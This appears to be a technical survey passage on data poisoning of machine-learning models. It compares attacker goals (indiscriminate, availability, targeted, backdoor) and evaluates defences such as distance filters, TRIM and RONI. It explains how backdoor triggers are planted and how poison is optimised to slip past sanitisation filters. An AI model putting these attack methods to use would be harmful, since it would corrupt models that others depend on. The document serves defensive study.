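# Choosing defences against data poisoning by the attacker's goal

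## What is data poisoning, and what do attackers want from it?

Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. The model learns its behaviour from examples, so anyone who can alter the examples can alter the behaviour without touching the software. Some attackers want to ruin the model, while others want it to make one particular mistake but otherwise work well.

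*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an early example, in which a contractor bidding for a job wants to stop the client from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the client spam that contains the names of the rival company, its products and its staff. The client's filter correctly labels these messages as spam. When it next retrains on incoming mail, it learns to treat those names as signs of spam and sends the rival's bid to the junk folder.

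SpamBayes, the free filter that Nelson and colleagues attacked, gives each word a score of roughly *s* / (*s* + *h*), where *s* is the share of spam messages containing the word and *h* is the share of good messages containing it. Suppose an inbox holds 2,500 spam and 2,500 good messages, and the rival's name appears in 20 of the good messages and no spam. The name's score is 0. After 100 spam messages containing it are added, *s* is 100/2,600, *h* is still 20/2,500, and the score is 0.83. SpamBayes then combines the scores of the most informative words to classify the whole message. In one test, the researchers added 300 attack emails to a 5,000-message inbox. Even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target message, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 targets.

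They also tried a cruder attack, using spam stuffed with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of good mail, which is bad enough that most people would switch it off.

One defence worked against only one of the two attacks. It trained the filter with and without each message, and threw out any message that made the filter clearly worse at sorting other mail. In a small preliminary experiment, this caught all the word-stuffed emails and no ordinary spam. It could not tell the contractor's emails from ordinary spam, because those emails make the filter missort one future message, which is not in the mail the defence uses to measure damage.

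### Training, testing and fine-tuning

Most research on poisoning concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. A training example for a classifier is an input, such as a photograph, together with a label, such as "dog". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions mostly match the labels. The builder then tests the model on held-out data, which are examples not used in training, and puts the model to use if it classifies enough of them correctly. This test can reveal only the faults that the held-out examples trigger.

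Training a large model from random weights is expensive, so many builders start from a pretrained model, which someone else has already trained on a large general dataset. They then fine-tune it by training it a little further on a smaller dataset of their own. Often they leave most of the network unchanged, use it to turn each input into a list of numbers called features, and train only a small classifier on those features.

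### The four goals

In *indiscriminate poisoning*, the attacker makes changes, often heavy ones, to a small share of the training data to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. The word-stuffed spam is one example. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives another, in which the attacker swaps the labels on some photographs of dogs and parrots, and the trained classifier draws the line between the two animals in the wrong place.

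In *availability poisoning*, the attacker slightly alters all or nearly all of the training examples so that a model learns nothing useful from them. The attacker is often the data's owner, who wants to publish pictures without letting strangers train models on them. Researchers call data altered this way by its owner *unlearnable examples*. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, added faint noise to every training picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The noise changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A network trained on the original pictures classified 92% of the clean test pictures correctly. The same kind of network trained on the altered pictures got 13% right, where guessing would get 10%. The noise works as a *shortcut*, an easy pattern that predicts the training labels but is unrelated to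 what the pictures show. The test pictures don't contain the noise, so a model that relies on it can't classify them reliably.

*Targeted poisoning* makes the model err on inputs the attacker has chosen but does not alter at test time. The contractor's emails are one example. Another would be a picture classifier poisoned to misclassify one particular photograph of a dog while sorting all other pictures of dogs and parrots correctly.

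A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains the attacker's *trigger*, such as a pattern or a phrase. In the best-known demonstration, from 2017, the trigger is a yellow sticker. The attacker puts the sticker on a small share of the stop signs in the training pictures and labels those pictures as speed-limit signs. The trained model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, but classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign.

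A backdoor therefore needs the attacker to act twice, once on the training data and once on the input. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) divides attacks mainly by whether they need this second step. Because the trigger has to appear in an input, a defender gets a second chance to catch the attack. With the other three goals, the inputs at test time are ordinary.

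The table compares the attackers' goals. Its figures for the share of data altered come from *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2024).

| Goal | Share of training data altered | Size of each change | Behaviour of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Part of it | Often large and visible | Errs on many ordinary inputs |
| Availability | Usually all of it | Too small to notice | Errs on most ordinary inputs |
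| Targeted | Usually under 10% | Often small | Errs on the chosen inputs only |
| Backdoor | Usually under 10% | Often small, sometimes a visible patch | Errs only when the trigger is present |

Whatever their goal, some attackers can change labels, as in the dog and parrot example. Others can only change the inputs, because a human expert or an outside service assigns the labels afterwards. These attackers need *clean-label* poisons, examples whose labels still look correct to a person.

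### Two meanings of "availability"

Terminology varies across the literature, and the meaning of "availability" varies the most. In computer security, it means that legitimate users can use a system. Nelson and colleagues used "availability attack" for any attack that makes a filter block good mail, so by their definition even the contractor's scheme against a single bid was a targeted availability attack.

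Later surveys tied the word "availability" to overall accuracy. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) treats "indiscriminate" and "availability" as synonyms, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds "untargeted" as a third. The taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses "availability poisoning" for any attack that degrades the whole model. Surveys such as *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still use the broad sense.

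A line of work that took off in 2021 reserves the term "availability attack" for small changes to the whole dataset. Yu and Sakuma list availability attacks and indiscriminate poisoning as separate types. In their scheme, an indiscriminate attacker may add new examples or change existing ones without limit, while an availability attacker may make only imperceptible changes to existing examples. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) instead calls attacks that make these imperceptible changes a special type of availability attack. Liu and colleagues list other names for them, including "generalization attacks" and "delusive attacks".

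As a result, one attack can fall into two categories. A 2019 method by Feng, Cai and Zhou adds slight noise to an entire training set. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* classifies it as an indiscriminate attack, while Yu and Sakuma classify it as an availability attack.

NIST's advice on availability poisoning includes removing suspicious examples before training, on the grounds that poisoned examples typically differ from regular ones. That is sensible when an attacker has corrupted a few per cent of the data, but when an attacker has altered every example slightly, there are no regular examples left for comparison. From here on, this report uses "availability poisoning" only in the narrow sense, and calls attacks that corrupt a small share of the data to lower accuracy "indiscriminate", even if their inventors used another name.

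In this report, "targeted" attacks do not include backdoors. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also excludes them, but *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) includes them. Writers on unlearnable examples disagree about who the attacker is. Liu and colleagues call the data owner the defender and the person training on scraped pictures the attacker, while Yu and Sakuma do the reverse. Here, the attacker is whoever alters the data, and the defender is whoever trains on it or uses the resulting model. This is only a naming convention. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) stress that the usual purpose of such data is protection, though they also warn that people could use it maliciously or against competitors.

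### Where attackers get in

An attacker can introduce poisoned data at three points. The most open is the data for training a model from scratch, much of which builders collect from the web without looking at each item. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish outsiders who leave corrupted material online for a collecting program to pick up from those who can send examples straight to a system, as anyone can with a spam filter or a chatbot that learns from its users. The first approach can work on a large scale because public image datasets often consist of lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on those lists have expired. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, an attacker who bought such domains could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset like LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images.

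The real cases of poisoning that NIST lists involve systems that kept learning from new submissions. In 2016, Twitter users took less than a day to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive messages. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to shift its spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. Someone also submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that many companies use to identify malware, which caused the service to misclassify that ransomware family. NIST still considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training.

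Attackers can also poison fine-tuning data. These datasets are smaller, so a fixed number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share of them. Language models go through several stages of training, and Zhao and colleagues count each as a possible point of attack.

The last opening is outsourced training. A company without enough computing power may send its dataset to an outside firm and get a finished model back, or it may download weights. A dishonest supplier then controls the whole training process, and the customer never sees what data went in. The customer can still test the model on held-out data. A model with ruined accuracy would fail that test, as *Wild Patterns Reloaded* points out, but a model with a backdoor would pass it.

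### How researchers measure an attack

This report uses three measures. The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary, unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, the attacked inputs are test inputs with the trigger added. For targeted poisoning, there may be only one attacked input per model, so researchers repeat the attack with different targets and count how often it works.

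The metric to check depends on the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate and availability attacks succeed by lowering clean accuracy, so a defender who sees high clean accuracy need not worry about either. High clean accuracy doesn't rule out a targeted attack or a backdoor, because those attackers want it to stay high.

A low poisoning rate can also understate how much text the attacker has added. In an experiment by Nelson and colleagues, word-stuffed spam made up only 2% of the messages but contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined.

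### Six families of defence

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* sorts more than 70 defences into six families. Three of them are forms of sanitisation, which means removing or repairing whatever looks suspicious.

- Training data sanitisation removes or repairs suspicious examples before training starts.
- Robust training changes the training procedure so that a few bad examples have less influence.
- Model inspection examines a finished model for signs that somebody has tampered with it.
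- Model sanitisation repairs a finished model, for instance by cutting out or retraining parts of it.
- Trigger reconstruction works backwards from a model with a backdoor to find the trigger.
- Test data sanitisation screens inputs as they arrive and stops those that seem to carry a trigger.

Cleaning the data requires access to it, and robust training requires control of the training run. A customer who has downloaded finished weights has neither, so they can use only the other four defences.

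## How does the attacker's goal decide which defences can work?

All four kinds of attack are versions of one optimisation problem. Writing out this problem shows what each attacker has to do to the data and the traces this leaves for a defence to use.

### One problem with two levels

The problem has two levels because two parties are optimising. The victim trains a model to fit the data, and the attacker picks the poison with that training in mind. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà and colleagues wrote a version that covers indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. In slightly simpler symbols, it is:

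- The attacker chooses *P* from *Δ* to make *a* × *L*(*V*, *w*) + *b* × *L*(*T*, *w*) as large as possible.
- The victim chooses *w* to make *L*(*D* ∪ *P*, *w*) as small as possible.

*D* is the training data the attacker leaves unchanged, and *P* is the data the attacker has altered or added. The victim trains on both, written *D* ∪ *P*, and *w* denotes the model's weights after training. *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit the labels of a set of examples. *V* is a set of ordinary inputs, representing those the model will receive in use, and *T* is a set of target inputs. *Δ* is the set of poisons available to the attacker, which limits how many examples can change and by how much. The coefficients *a* and *b* encode the attacker's goal. A value of +1 means the attacker wants to raise the corresponding loss, −1 means the attacker wants to lower it, and 0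 means the attacker ignores it.

*T* need not contain the exact input the attacker cares about. Someone who wants a car's camera to misread a certain road sign can't know what the light will be like, so they would fill *T* with similar pictures. Cinà and colleagues warn that in many published attacks, researchers tune the poison to one exact test image, so the attack may fail on a slightly different picture of the same thing.

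The attacker can change the model's weights, *w*, only through the victim's training, so in principle they have to train a new model to score each candidate poison. Calculus can avoid this retraining, but the exact method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of weights, which makes it too slow for modern networks. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) reduces the computing time by running the training steps backwards to trace each poisoned example's effect, without having to store every step.

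Finding a provably optimal poisoning attack is still feasible only in tiny cases. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* did this for a one-layer model with 100 training examples. Within an hour, the solver could prove an attack optimal only if the attacker flipped five labels or fewer.

### Which losses the attacker raises and lowers

An indiscriminate attacker wants errors on ordinary inputs and has no particular target, so *a* is +1 and *b* is 0. A targeted attacker wants the model to keep working on ordinary inputs, so *a* is −1.

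The sign of *b* depends on how the attacker labels the inputs in *T*. Suppose the target is a photograph of a dog, and the model gives "dog" a probability of 90% and "parrot" 10%. The most common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the label, so the loss is 0.11 if the label in *T* is "dog" and 2.30 if it is "parrot". An attacker who wants the answer "parrot" labels the photograph "parrot" and lowers the loss, so *b* is −1. An attacker who is happy with any wrong answer labels it "dog" and raises the loss, so *b* is +1.

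Backdoors have the same signs as targeted attacks. The difference is that the inputs in *T* carry the trigger.

| Attack | *a* | *b* | Contents of *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | +1 | 0 | Not used |
| Availability | +1 | 0 | Not used |
| Targeted, one chosen wrong label | −1 | −1 | Unaltered inputs with the attacker's label |
| Targeted, any wrong label | −1 | +1 | Unaltered inputs with correct labels |
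| Backdoor, one chosen wrong label | −1 | −1 | Inputs with the trigger and the attacker's label |
| Backdoor, any wrong label | −1 | +1 | Inputs with the trigger and correct labels |

The first two rows assume that *V* has correct labels. An indiscriminate attacker who wants particular errors, such as every dog classified as a parrot, would relabel *V* with those errors and set *a* to −1.

Some of these signs differ from those in the survey. Cinà and colleagues put a minus sign before the second term, so their coefficient *β* equals −*b*. For targeted and backdoor attacks, their unifying section gives *β* = −1 when the attacker wants a specific wrong label and *β* = 1 when any wrong label will do. These two values appear to be swapped. With *β* = −1, the poison would raise the loss on "parrot" and push the model away from the answer the attacker wants. The survey's earlier equations for both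 attacks minimise the two losses together, which corresponds to *β* = 1.

Two other papers support the signs in the table. Muñoz-González and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the loss when the attacker chooses the labels. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) describes a backdoor attacker who minimises the loss on inputs that contain the trigger and are labelled with the target class.

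Indiscriminate and availability attacks have identical coefficients and differ only in *Δ*, which represents the attacker's limits. A defender therefore needs to know these limits as well as the attacker's goal.

The two-level problem describes what an attacker wants, but not always how the attack works. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that several methods for making unlearnable examples are presented as solving a two-level problem, but have the attacker and the model lower the same loss.

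The shortcut that this noise creates has less effect on a model already pretrained on images. Li, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 84% with unaltered training data, 62% with noise from one of these simpler methods, and 14% with noise from their own two-level method.

### Four traces

The attacker's goal affects four things a defender might observe: how many training examples change, how much each one changes, whether accuracy on clean inputs falls, and whether someone has altered the test input.

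The fewer examples an attacker changes, the larger each change has to be. An indiscriminate attacker controls a small share of the data and has to change the model's behaviour on thousands of inputs, so each poisoned example needs a strong influence. This usually means a wrong label or an unusual input. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) notes that such points can be very easy to detect, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to limit how far they differ from clean data. Cinà and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that these smaller changes do less damage.

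An availability attacker has to alter nearly every picture, because any left unaltered would still teach the model what the classes look like.

A targeted attacker only has to change the model's answer for one input, and a few hundred slightly altered pictures can be enough. A backdoor also needs few poisoned examples, because a consistent trigger is easy for the model to learn.

The sign of *a* decides whether clean accuracy falls, and the contents of *T* decide whether the test input is altered.

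An invented example shows how large these traces are. Suppose a builder collects 50,000 training images in ten classes and has 10,000 test images from a source that no attacker can reach. Before training, the builder sets aside 5,000 of the collected images as a validation set. A model trained on clean data gets 9,400 of the test images right (94%).

| Goal | Training images changed | Size of each change | Correct on 10,000 trusted images | Correct on 5,000 collected images | Test input altered |
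|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | None | 9,400 | 4,700 | No |
| Indiscriminate | 1,500 | Large | 8,600 | About 4,200 | No |
| Availability | 50,000 | Tiny | About 1,000 | Nearly 5,000 | No |
| Targeted | 500 | Small | 9,399 | About 4,700 | No |
| Backdoor | 500 | Small, or a visible patch | About 9,400 | About 4,700 | Yes |

In the targeted row, one extra error lowers accuracy from 94.00% to 93.99%. *SAGE* reports an experiment with 20 poisoned datasets of 50,000 images, each with 500 altered images and its own target. All 20 attacks worked. The models' average accuracy was 94.57%, with a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, or seven test images, so a single extra error can't be distinguished from the normal variation between models. If the test set doesn't include the attacker's photograph, the attack may not change the measured accuracy.

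High accuracy rules out an availability attack only if the test images come from a source the attacker could not reach. In the availability row, the 5,000 collected images carry the same kind of noise as the rest, so a model that has learned only the noise classifies nearly all of them correctly. The builder then sees a better score than a clean dataset would give. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* measured this effect with one standard type of noise. The model scored 99.99% on validation images with the noise and 10.02% on clean ones.

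An indiscriminate attack is easier to spot with collected data. If 3% of the images are corrupted, the other 97% of the validation set is still clean and will show the fall in accuracy.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* trained simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, from 90.1% to 83.0%. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%.

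In a separate test, a small white square was added to 20% of the training images, and those images were all relabelled as a single class. Logistic regression kept a clean accuracy of 89.8%, and the attack success rate was 98.8%. But on pictures of clothing, the same type of backdoor lowered another linear classifier's clean accuracy by 3.3 points, more than label flipping lowered the random forest's. So the size of a drop in accuracy is a poor guide to which attack took place.

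### What each family of defence needs

Training data sanitisation often looks for outliers, so it needs the poisoned examples to be a minority that differs from the rest. Heavy indiscriminate poisoning meets both conditions. Targeted attacks and clean-label backdoors meet the first, but their small changes make the differences harder to detect. Against availability poisoning, sanitisation has to repair the images, because removing the altered ones would leave almost nothing to train on.

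Many robust training methods also assume that most of the data is clean. One common method splits the data among many small models and combines their outputs by vote, so that a few poisoned examples can affect only a few votes. That limit no longer holds if every example is poisoned, because every model is then trained on poisoned data.

Trigger reconstruction looks for a small change to inputs that reliably makes a model misclassify them. A backdoor attack trains the model to respond to such a change, which is called the trigger. Indiscriminate, availability and targeted attacks do not plant a trigger, so the method has nothing to reconstruct.

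Test data sanitisation can't stop an indiscriminate attack, because it screens the inputs and the fault is in the model. In the invented case, the model makes 800 extra errors, all on ordinary, unaltered images. Sanitisation can't stop an availability attack for the same reason.

It is less clear whether screening can stop targeted poisoning, since the target image is unaltered. Cinà and colleagues suggest that it could, because the model behaves implausibly on images very similar to the target. For instance, it might classify the dog photograph as a parrot but slightly noisier copies as dogs.

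Model inspection and model sanitisation have mainly targeted backdoors. Inspecting the model is less necessary against an indiscriminate attack, because testing it on trusted images already reveals the damage.

### The record in 2022 and what has changed

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* lists which defences researchers had tested against which attacks. The table below shows the number of papers for each combination. Some papers appear in several cells, and "impossible" marks combinations that the survey rules out.

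The backdoor rows differ in the trigger and in how the attacker plants it. A patch covers a small area of the picture, while a blended trigger spreads a faint pattern or distortion across the whole picture. A semantic trigger is something that fits naturally in the scene, such as sunglasses on a face. With a hidden patch, the training pictures look normal, but the network gives them features similar to those of pictures with the patch. "Optimised" means that the attacker computes the poison by tackling the two-level problem.

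| Attack | Training data sanitisation | Robust training | Model inspection | Model sanitisation | Trigger reconstruction | Test data sanitisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate, flipped labels | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Indiscriminate, optimised | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Availability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Targeted | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Impossible | 0 |
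| Backdoor, patch | 6 | 9 | 13 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Backdoor, blended | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Backdoor, semantic | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Backdoor, hidden patch | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor, optimised | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The survey's name for the availability row is "indiscriminate clean-label bilevel", where "bilevel" means two-level.

By the survey's count, researchers had tested around fifty defences against patch triggers, eleven against semantic triggers, only one against optimised backdoors that use a patch, and none against availability attacks. These counts reflect research effort more than how well the defences worked. Researchers had tested only about a sixth of the defences against more than one kind of trigger.

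The availability row is no longer empty. Its zero for robust training was already doubtful in 2022, because *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) credits Tao and colleagues with using adversarial training against unlearnable examples in 2021. The 2023 paper also added a robust training method that needs less computation. For training data sanitisation, *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) offers a way to clean the altered pictures. Its detection method also found almost all of the altered pictures when only part of the dataset was unlearnable.

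Researchers have also done more work on cleaning data that contains clean-label backdoors. The survey had listed only one sanitisation defence for hidden patches and none for optimised triggers. *SAGE* tested five cleaning methods on four clean-label backdoors, including one with an optimised trigger. It also tested five methods on three targeted attacks, and two of those methods were the same ones it tested on the backdoors.

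The paper's own method, also called SAGE, starts from a few images that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of the strongest targeted attack from at least 95% to zero. The backdoors, which succeeded about 90% of the time without a defence, still worked on 13% to 46% of images with the trigger after cleaning. One rival method cut the success rate of all four backdoors to about 10% or less, but it discarded so much data that accuracy on clean images fell to around 50%.

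The other zeros in the table are a record of 2022, and do not show that those gaps remain today.

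## What protects a model when a few corrupted examples are meant to ruin its accuracy?

The simplest indiscriminate attack is label flipping, in which the attacker gives some inputs wrong labels without changing the inputs themselves. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, randomly flipping 5% of the labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.4 points on handwritten digits, and that of a linear support vector machine (SVM), another simple classifier, by 5.2 points on pictures of clothing. The random forest lost less than one point on both datasets at every rate tested.

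Poisoned examples can do more damage if the attacker optimises them. This means tackling the two-level problem by moving each example in whatever direction most increases the retrained model's loss on ordinary inputs.

### Why each poisoned example has to pull hard

Each training example pulls on the model's weights. Its pull is the direction and strength with which training on that example alone would move them (mathematically, minus the gradient of its loss). Training settles where the pulls of all the examples cancel out. Suppose there are *n* clean examples and the attacker adds *εn* poisoned ones. Then, leaving aside any penalty on large weights, the finished model satisfies:

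average pull of the poisoned examples = −(1/*ε*) × average pull of the clean examples

When a model has bad weights, the clean examples on average pull it towards better ones. If *ε* is 3%, meaning three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the poisoned examples' average pull has to be about 33 times as strong as the clean examples' to keep the model at the bad weights.

For an SVM, a misclassified example's influence on the model grows with the size of its feature values. In regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, the influence also grows with the prediction error. So an attacker who wants a strong influence tends to produce examples that lie far from the rest of their class, that the model fits badly, or that visibly lower accuracy. Each of the three defences below measures one of these signs.

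### Distance filters

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) analysed two filters for data with two classes. Let *x* be an example's list of features and *y* its label. Let *μ*(*y*) be the centre (average) of the class labelled *y*, and *μ*(−*y*) the centre of the other class.

- The sphere rule keeps an example if ‖*x* − *μ*(*y*)‖ ≤ *r*.
- The slab rule keeps an example if |(*x* − *μ*(*y*)) · (*μ*(*y*) − *μ*(−*y*))| ≤ *s*.

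The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and the dot means multiplying matching features and adding the results. The sphere rule therefore limits distance from the class centre in every direction, while the slab rule limits it only along the line joining the two centres.

Suppose a spam filter uses two features, with good mail centred at (0, 0) and spam at (4, 0), and the defender sets *r* = 3 and *s* = 8. The table shows what happens to four emails labelled "spam".

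| Email's features | Distance from spam centre | Slab score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 16 | Both rules discard it |
| (1.5, 0) | 2.5 | 10 | Only the slab rule discards it |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 0 | Only the sphere rule discards it |
| (2.5, 2) | 2.5 | 6 | Both rules keep it |

An attacker would choose something like the email at (2.5, 2), which lies partly towards the good mail and partly off to the side. There is much more room to place emails off to the side with thousands of features, most of them irrelevant to the classification, than with only two.

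Steinhardt and colleagues first assume, unrealistically, that the defender knows the true class centres. They illustrate the filters with thresholds that discard about 30% of clean data. Their attack repeatedly finds the most harmful example that the filters would keep, adds it to the training data, and adjusts the model. The same calculation gives an approximate upper limit on the damage any attack could do.

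The filters worked well on two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) and Dogfish (pictures of dogs and fish). Even with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, no attack the researchers tried pushed an SVM's error above 4%, and the calculated limits on the error were 7% and 10%. The filters failed on IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews that the model sorts into positive and negative. Adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and the class centres are not well separated.

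A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poison. In the spam example, suppose the data has 100 genuine spam emails and 100 good ones, and the attacker adds 50 copies of the email at (0, 0) labelled "spam". The spam centre moves from (4, 0) to about (2.67, 0). The copies are now 2.67 from that centre and have a slab score of 7.1, so both rules keep them.

Steinhardt and colleagues found that the same weakness mattered in practice. When the filters used centres computed from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. Both datasets stayed safe at 5% poison or less.

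The defender can stop the attacker from shifting the centres by computing them from a clean starting set that the attacker cannot alter, as *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes. The attacker may still know the filter's exact rule. This defence would not have worked on IMDB, where the attack succeeded even when the filter used the true centres. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) cites the IMDB failure as a reason not to consider either filter viable, and treats a different method, trimmed-loss fitting, as the state of the art for regression.

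### Trimmed-loss fitting

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, proposed a defence for linear regression called TRIM. The defender has *N* training examples and an estimate, *p*, of how many are poisoned. TRIM then works as follows:

1. Pick *N* − *p* examples at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the model's error on all *N* examples.
3. Keep the *N* − *p* examples with the smallest errors and refit the model to those.
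4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

Suppose a model predicts a house's price as *w* times its size. Four genuine houses have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 and prices equal to their sizes, so the right *w* is 1. The attacker adds a house of size 5 with a price of 0. If TRIM's first random choice of four houses leaves out the smallest and includes the poisoned one, the fit gives *w* = 0.54. The errors are 0.46, 0.93, 1.39 and 1.85 on the genuine houses and 2.69 on the poisoned one. TRIM drops the poisoned house, which has the largest error, brings back the smallest house, and refits to get *w* = 1.

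The method's guarantee holds however the attacker built the poison. Suppose 250 poisoned examples are added to 1,000 clean ones, and the defender keeps the 1,000 that allow the lowest total loss. At least 750 of those must be clean. The total loss on these 750 can't exceed that of a model trained only on the clean data, measured over all 1,000 clean examples, because the defender could have kept exactly those. So the average squared error on the 750 is at most 1,000/750, or about 1.33, times the clean model's average.

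The guarantee has three limits. It covers 750 clean examples but doesn't limit the model's error on the other 250. It applies to the best possible choice of 1,000 examples, but TRIM may choose a worse set. It also requires most of the examples to be clean.

In tests on health, loan and house-price data, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. Standard methods from robust statistics did far worse. They were designed for random noise, whereas Jagielski and colleagues' attacks used points that resembled the genuine data. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) shows that poison designed to stay hidden can still get past defences for regression.

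The main practical difficulty with TRIM is choosing *p*, the number of examples the defender assumes are poisoned. If *p* is too low, poison stays in the data. Setting it too high removes good examples as well. For instance, if 50 of 1,050 examples are poisoned and the defender assumes 250, TRIM discards at least 200 good ones.

### Rejecting examples that lower accuracy

Nelson and colleagues' spam-filter defence, which caught the word-stuffed emails but not the contractor's, is called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). The defender trains the filter on a small trusted training set, with and without the candidate email, and compares the errors on a separate trusted test set. If the filter misclassifies 30 of 1,000 trusted emails without the candidate and 55 with it, the defender rejects the candidate. Repeating the comparison with several training sets reduces the effect of chance.

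RONI needs no assumption about what poison looks like, but it needs an extra round of training for every candidate. It also tests examples one at a time, so it can miss damage that comes from many examples acting together. In one attack on a small neural network, described below, 1,260 poisoned images caused about 150 extra errors on 10,000 test images, or roughly one for every eight poisoned images. That effect is far too small to detect by adding a single image to a large training set. A small training set makes each example's effect easier to see, but the defender then measures it on a different model from the one they plan to use.

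Jagielski and colleagues also tested RONI on regression, and reported that TRIM reduced the error by a factor of 71 compared with it.

### Poison designed to pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, assumed that the attacker knows a filter is in use but not which one. They tested the same poison against five filters, one at a time. Two were the sphere and slab rules. A loss filter discarded the examples that a model trained on all the data fitted worst. Another found the few directions that accounted for most of the variation in the data and discarded examples that lay largely outside them. The last discarded examples far from their nearest neighbours. The attacker could add 3% poison, and each filter discarded 5% of each class.

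One of the attack's two ideas is to place the poisoned examples close together. Clean examples pull the weights in many directions and mostly cancel out, but clustered poisoned examples all pull the same way, so their total effect can be large even if no single example stands out. Clustering also defeats several of the filters. Each poisoned example has other poisoned examples as close neighbours, and if there are enough of them in one place, the model learns to fit them, so their loss is low.

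The other idea is to build the filters into the optimisation. In the two-level problem, *Δ* is the set of poisons available to the attacker, and Koh and colleagues restricted it to examples that the filters were likely to keep. The restricted problem takes too much computation to solve exactly, so they tried three approximations. One estimates how moving a poisoned example would change the test loss. Another replaces the test loss with the training loss, which is easier to maximise. The third starts by picking a set of bad weights, then looks for a few poisoned examples that would make training produce them.

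| Dataset | Task | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Spam or good email | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative review | 12% | 29% |

The five filters stopped older attacks that did not account for them, and plain label flipping is weak against them. But none of them is a reliable defence on this kind of text data against an attacker who plans for it.

Filters that remove a fixed share of the data also discard good examples. The Enron training set that Steinhardt and colleagues used has 4,137 emails. Adding 3% poison brings in 124 more, and removing 5% of the total then takes out about 213. Even a perfect filter would discard about 90 good emails to reach that quota, and one that missed all the poison would discard about 213.

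### A defence built for one attack

Clustering among poisoned examples can also help reveal them, and Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) use it to defend against Beta Poisoning in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*. Beta Poisoning is an indiscriminate attack that works mainly against linear classifiers. It takes little computation because it avoids the two-level problem and never has to retrain the model. To poison a classifier of 1s and 7s, the attacker could blend several real 7s, adjust the blend until it is as typical of the 7s as possible, and label the result "1".

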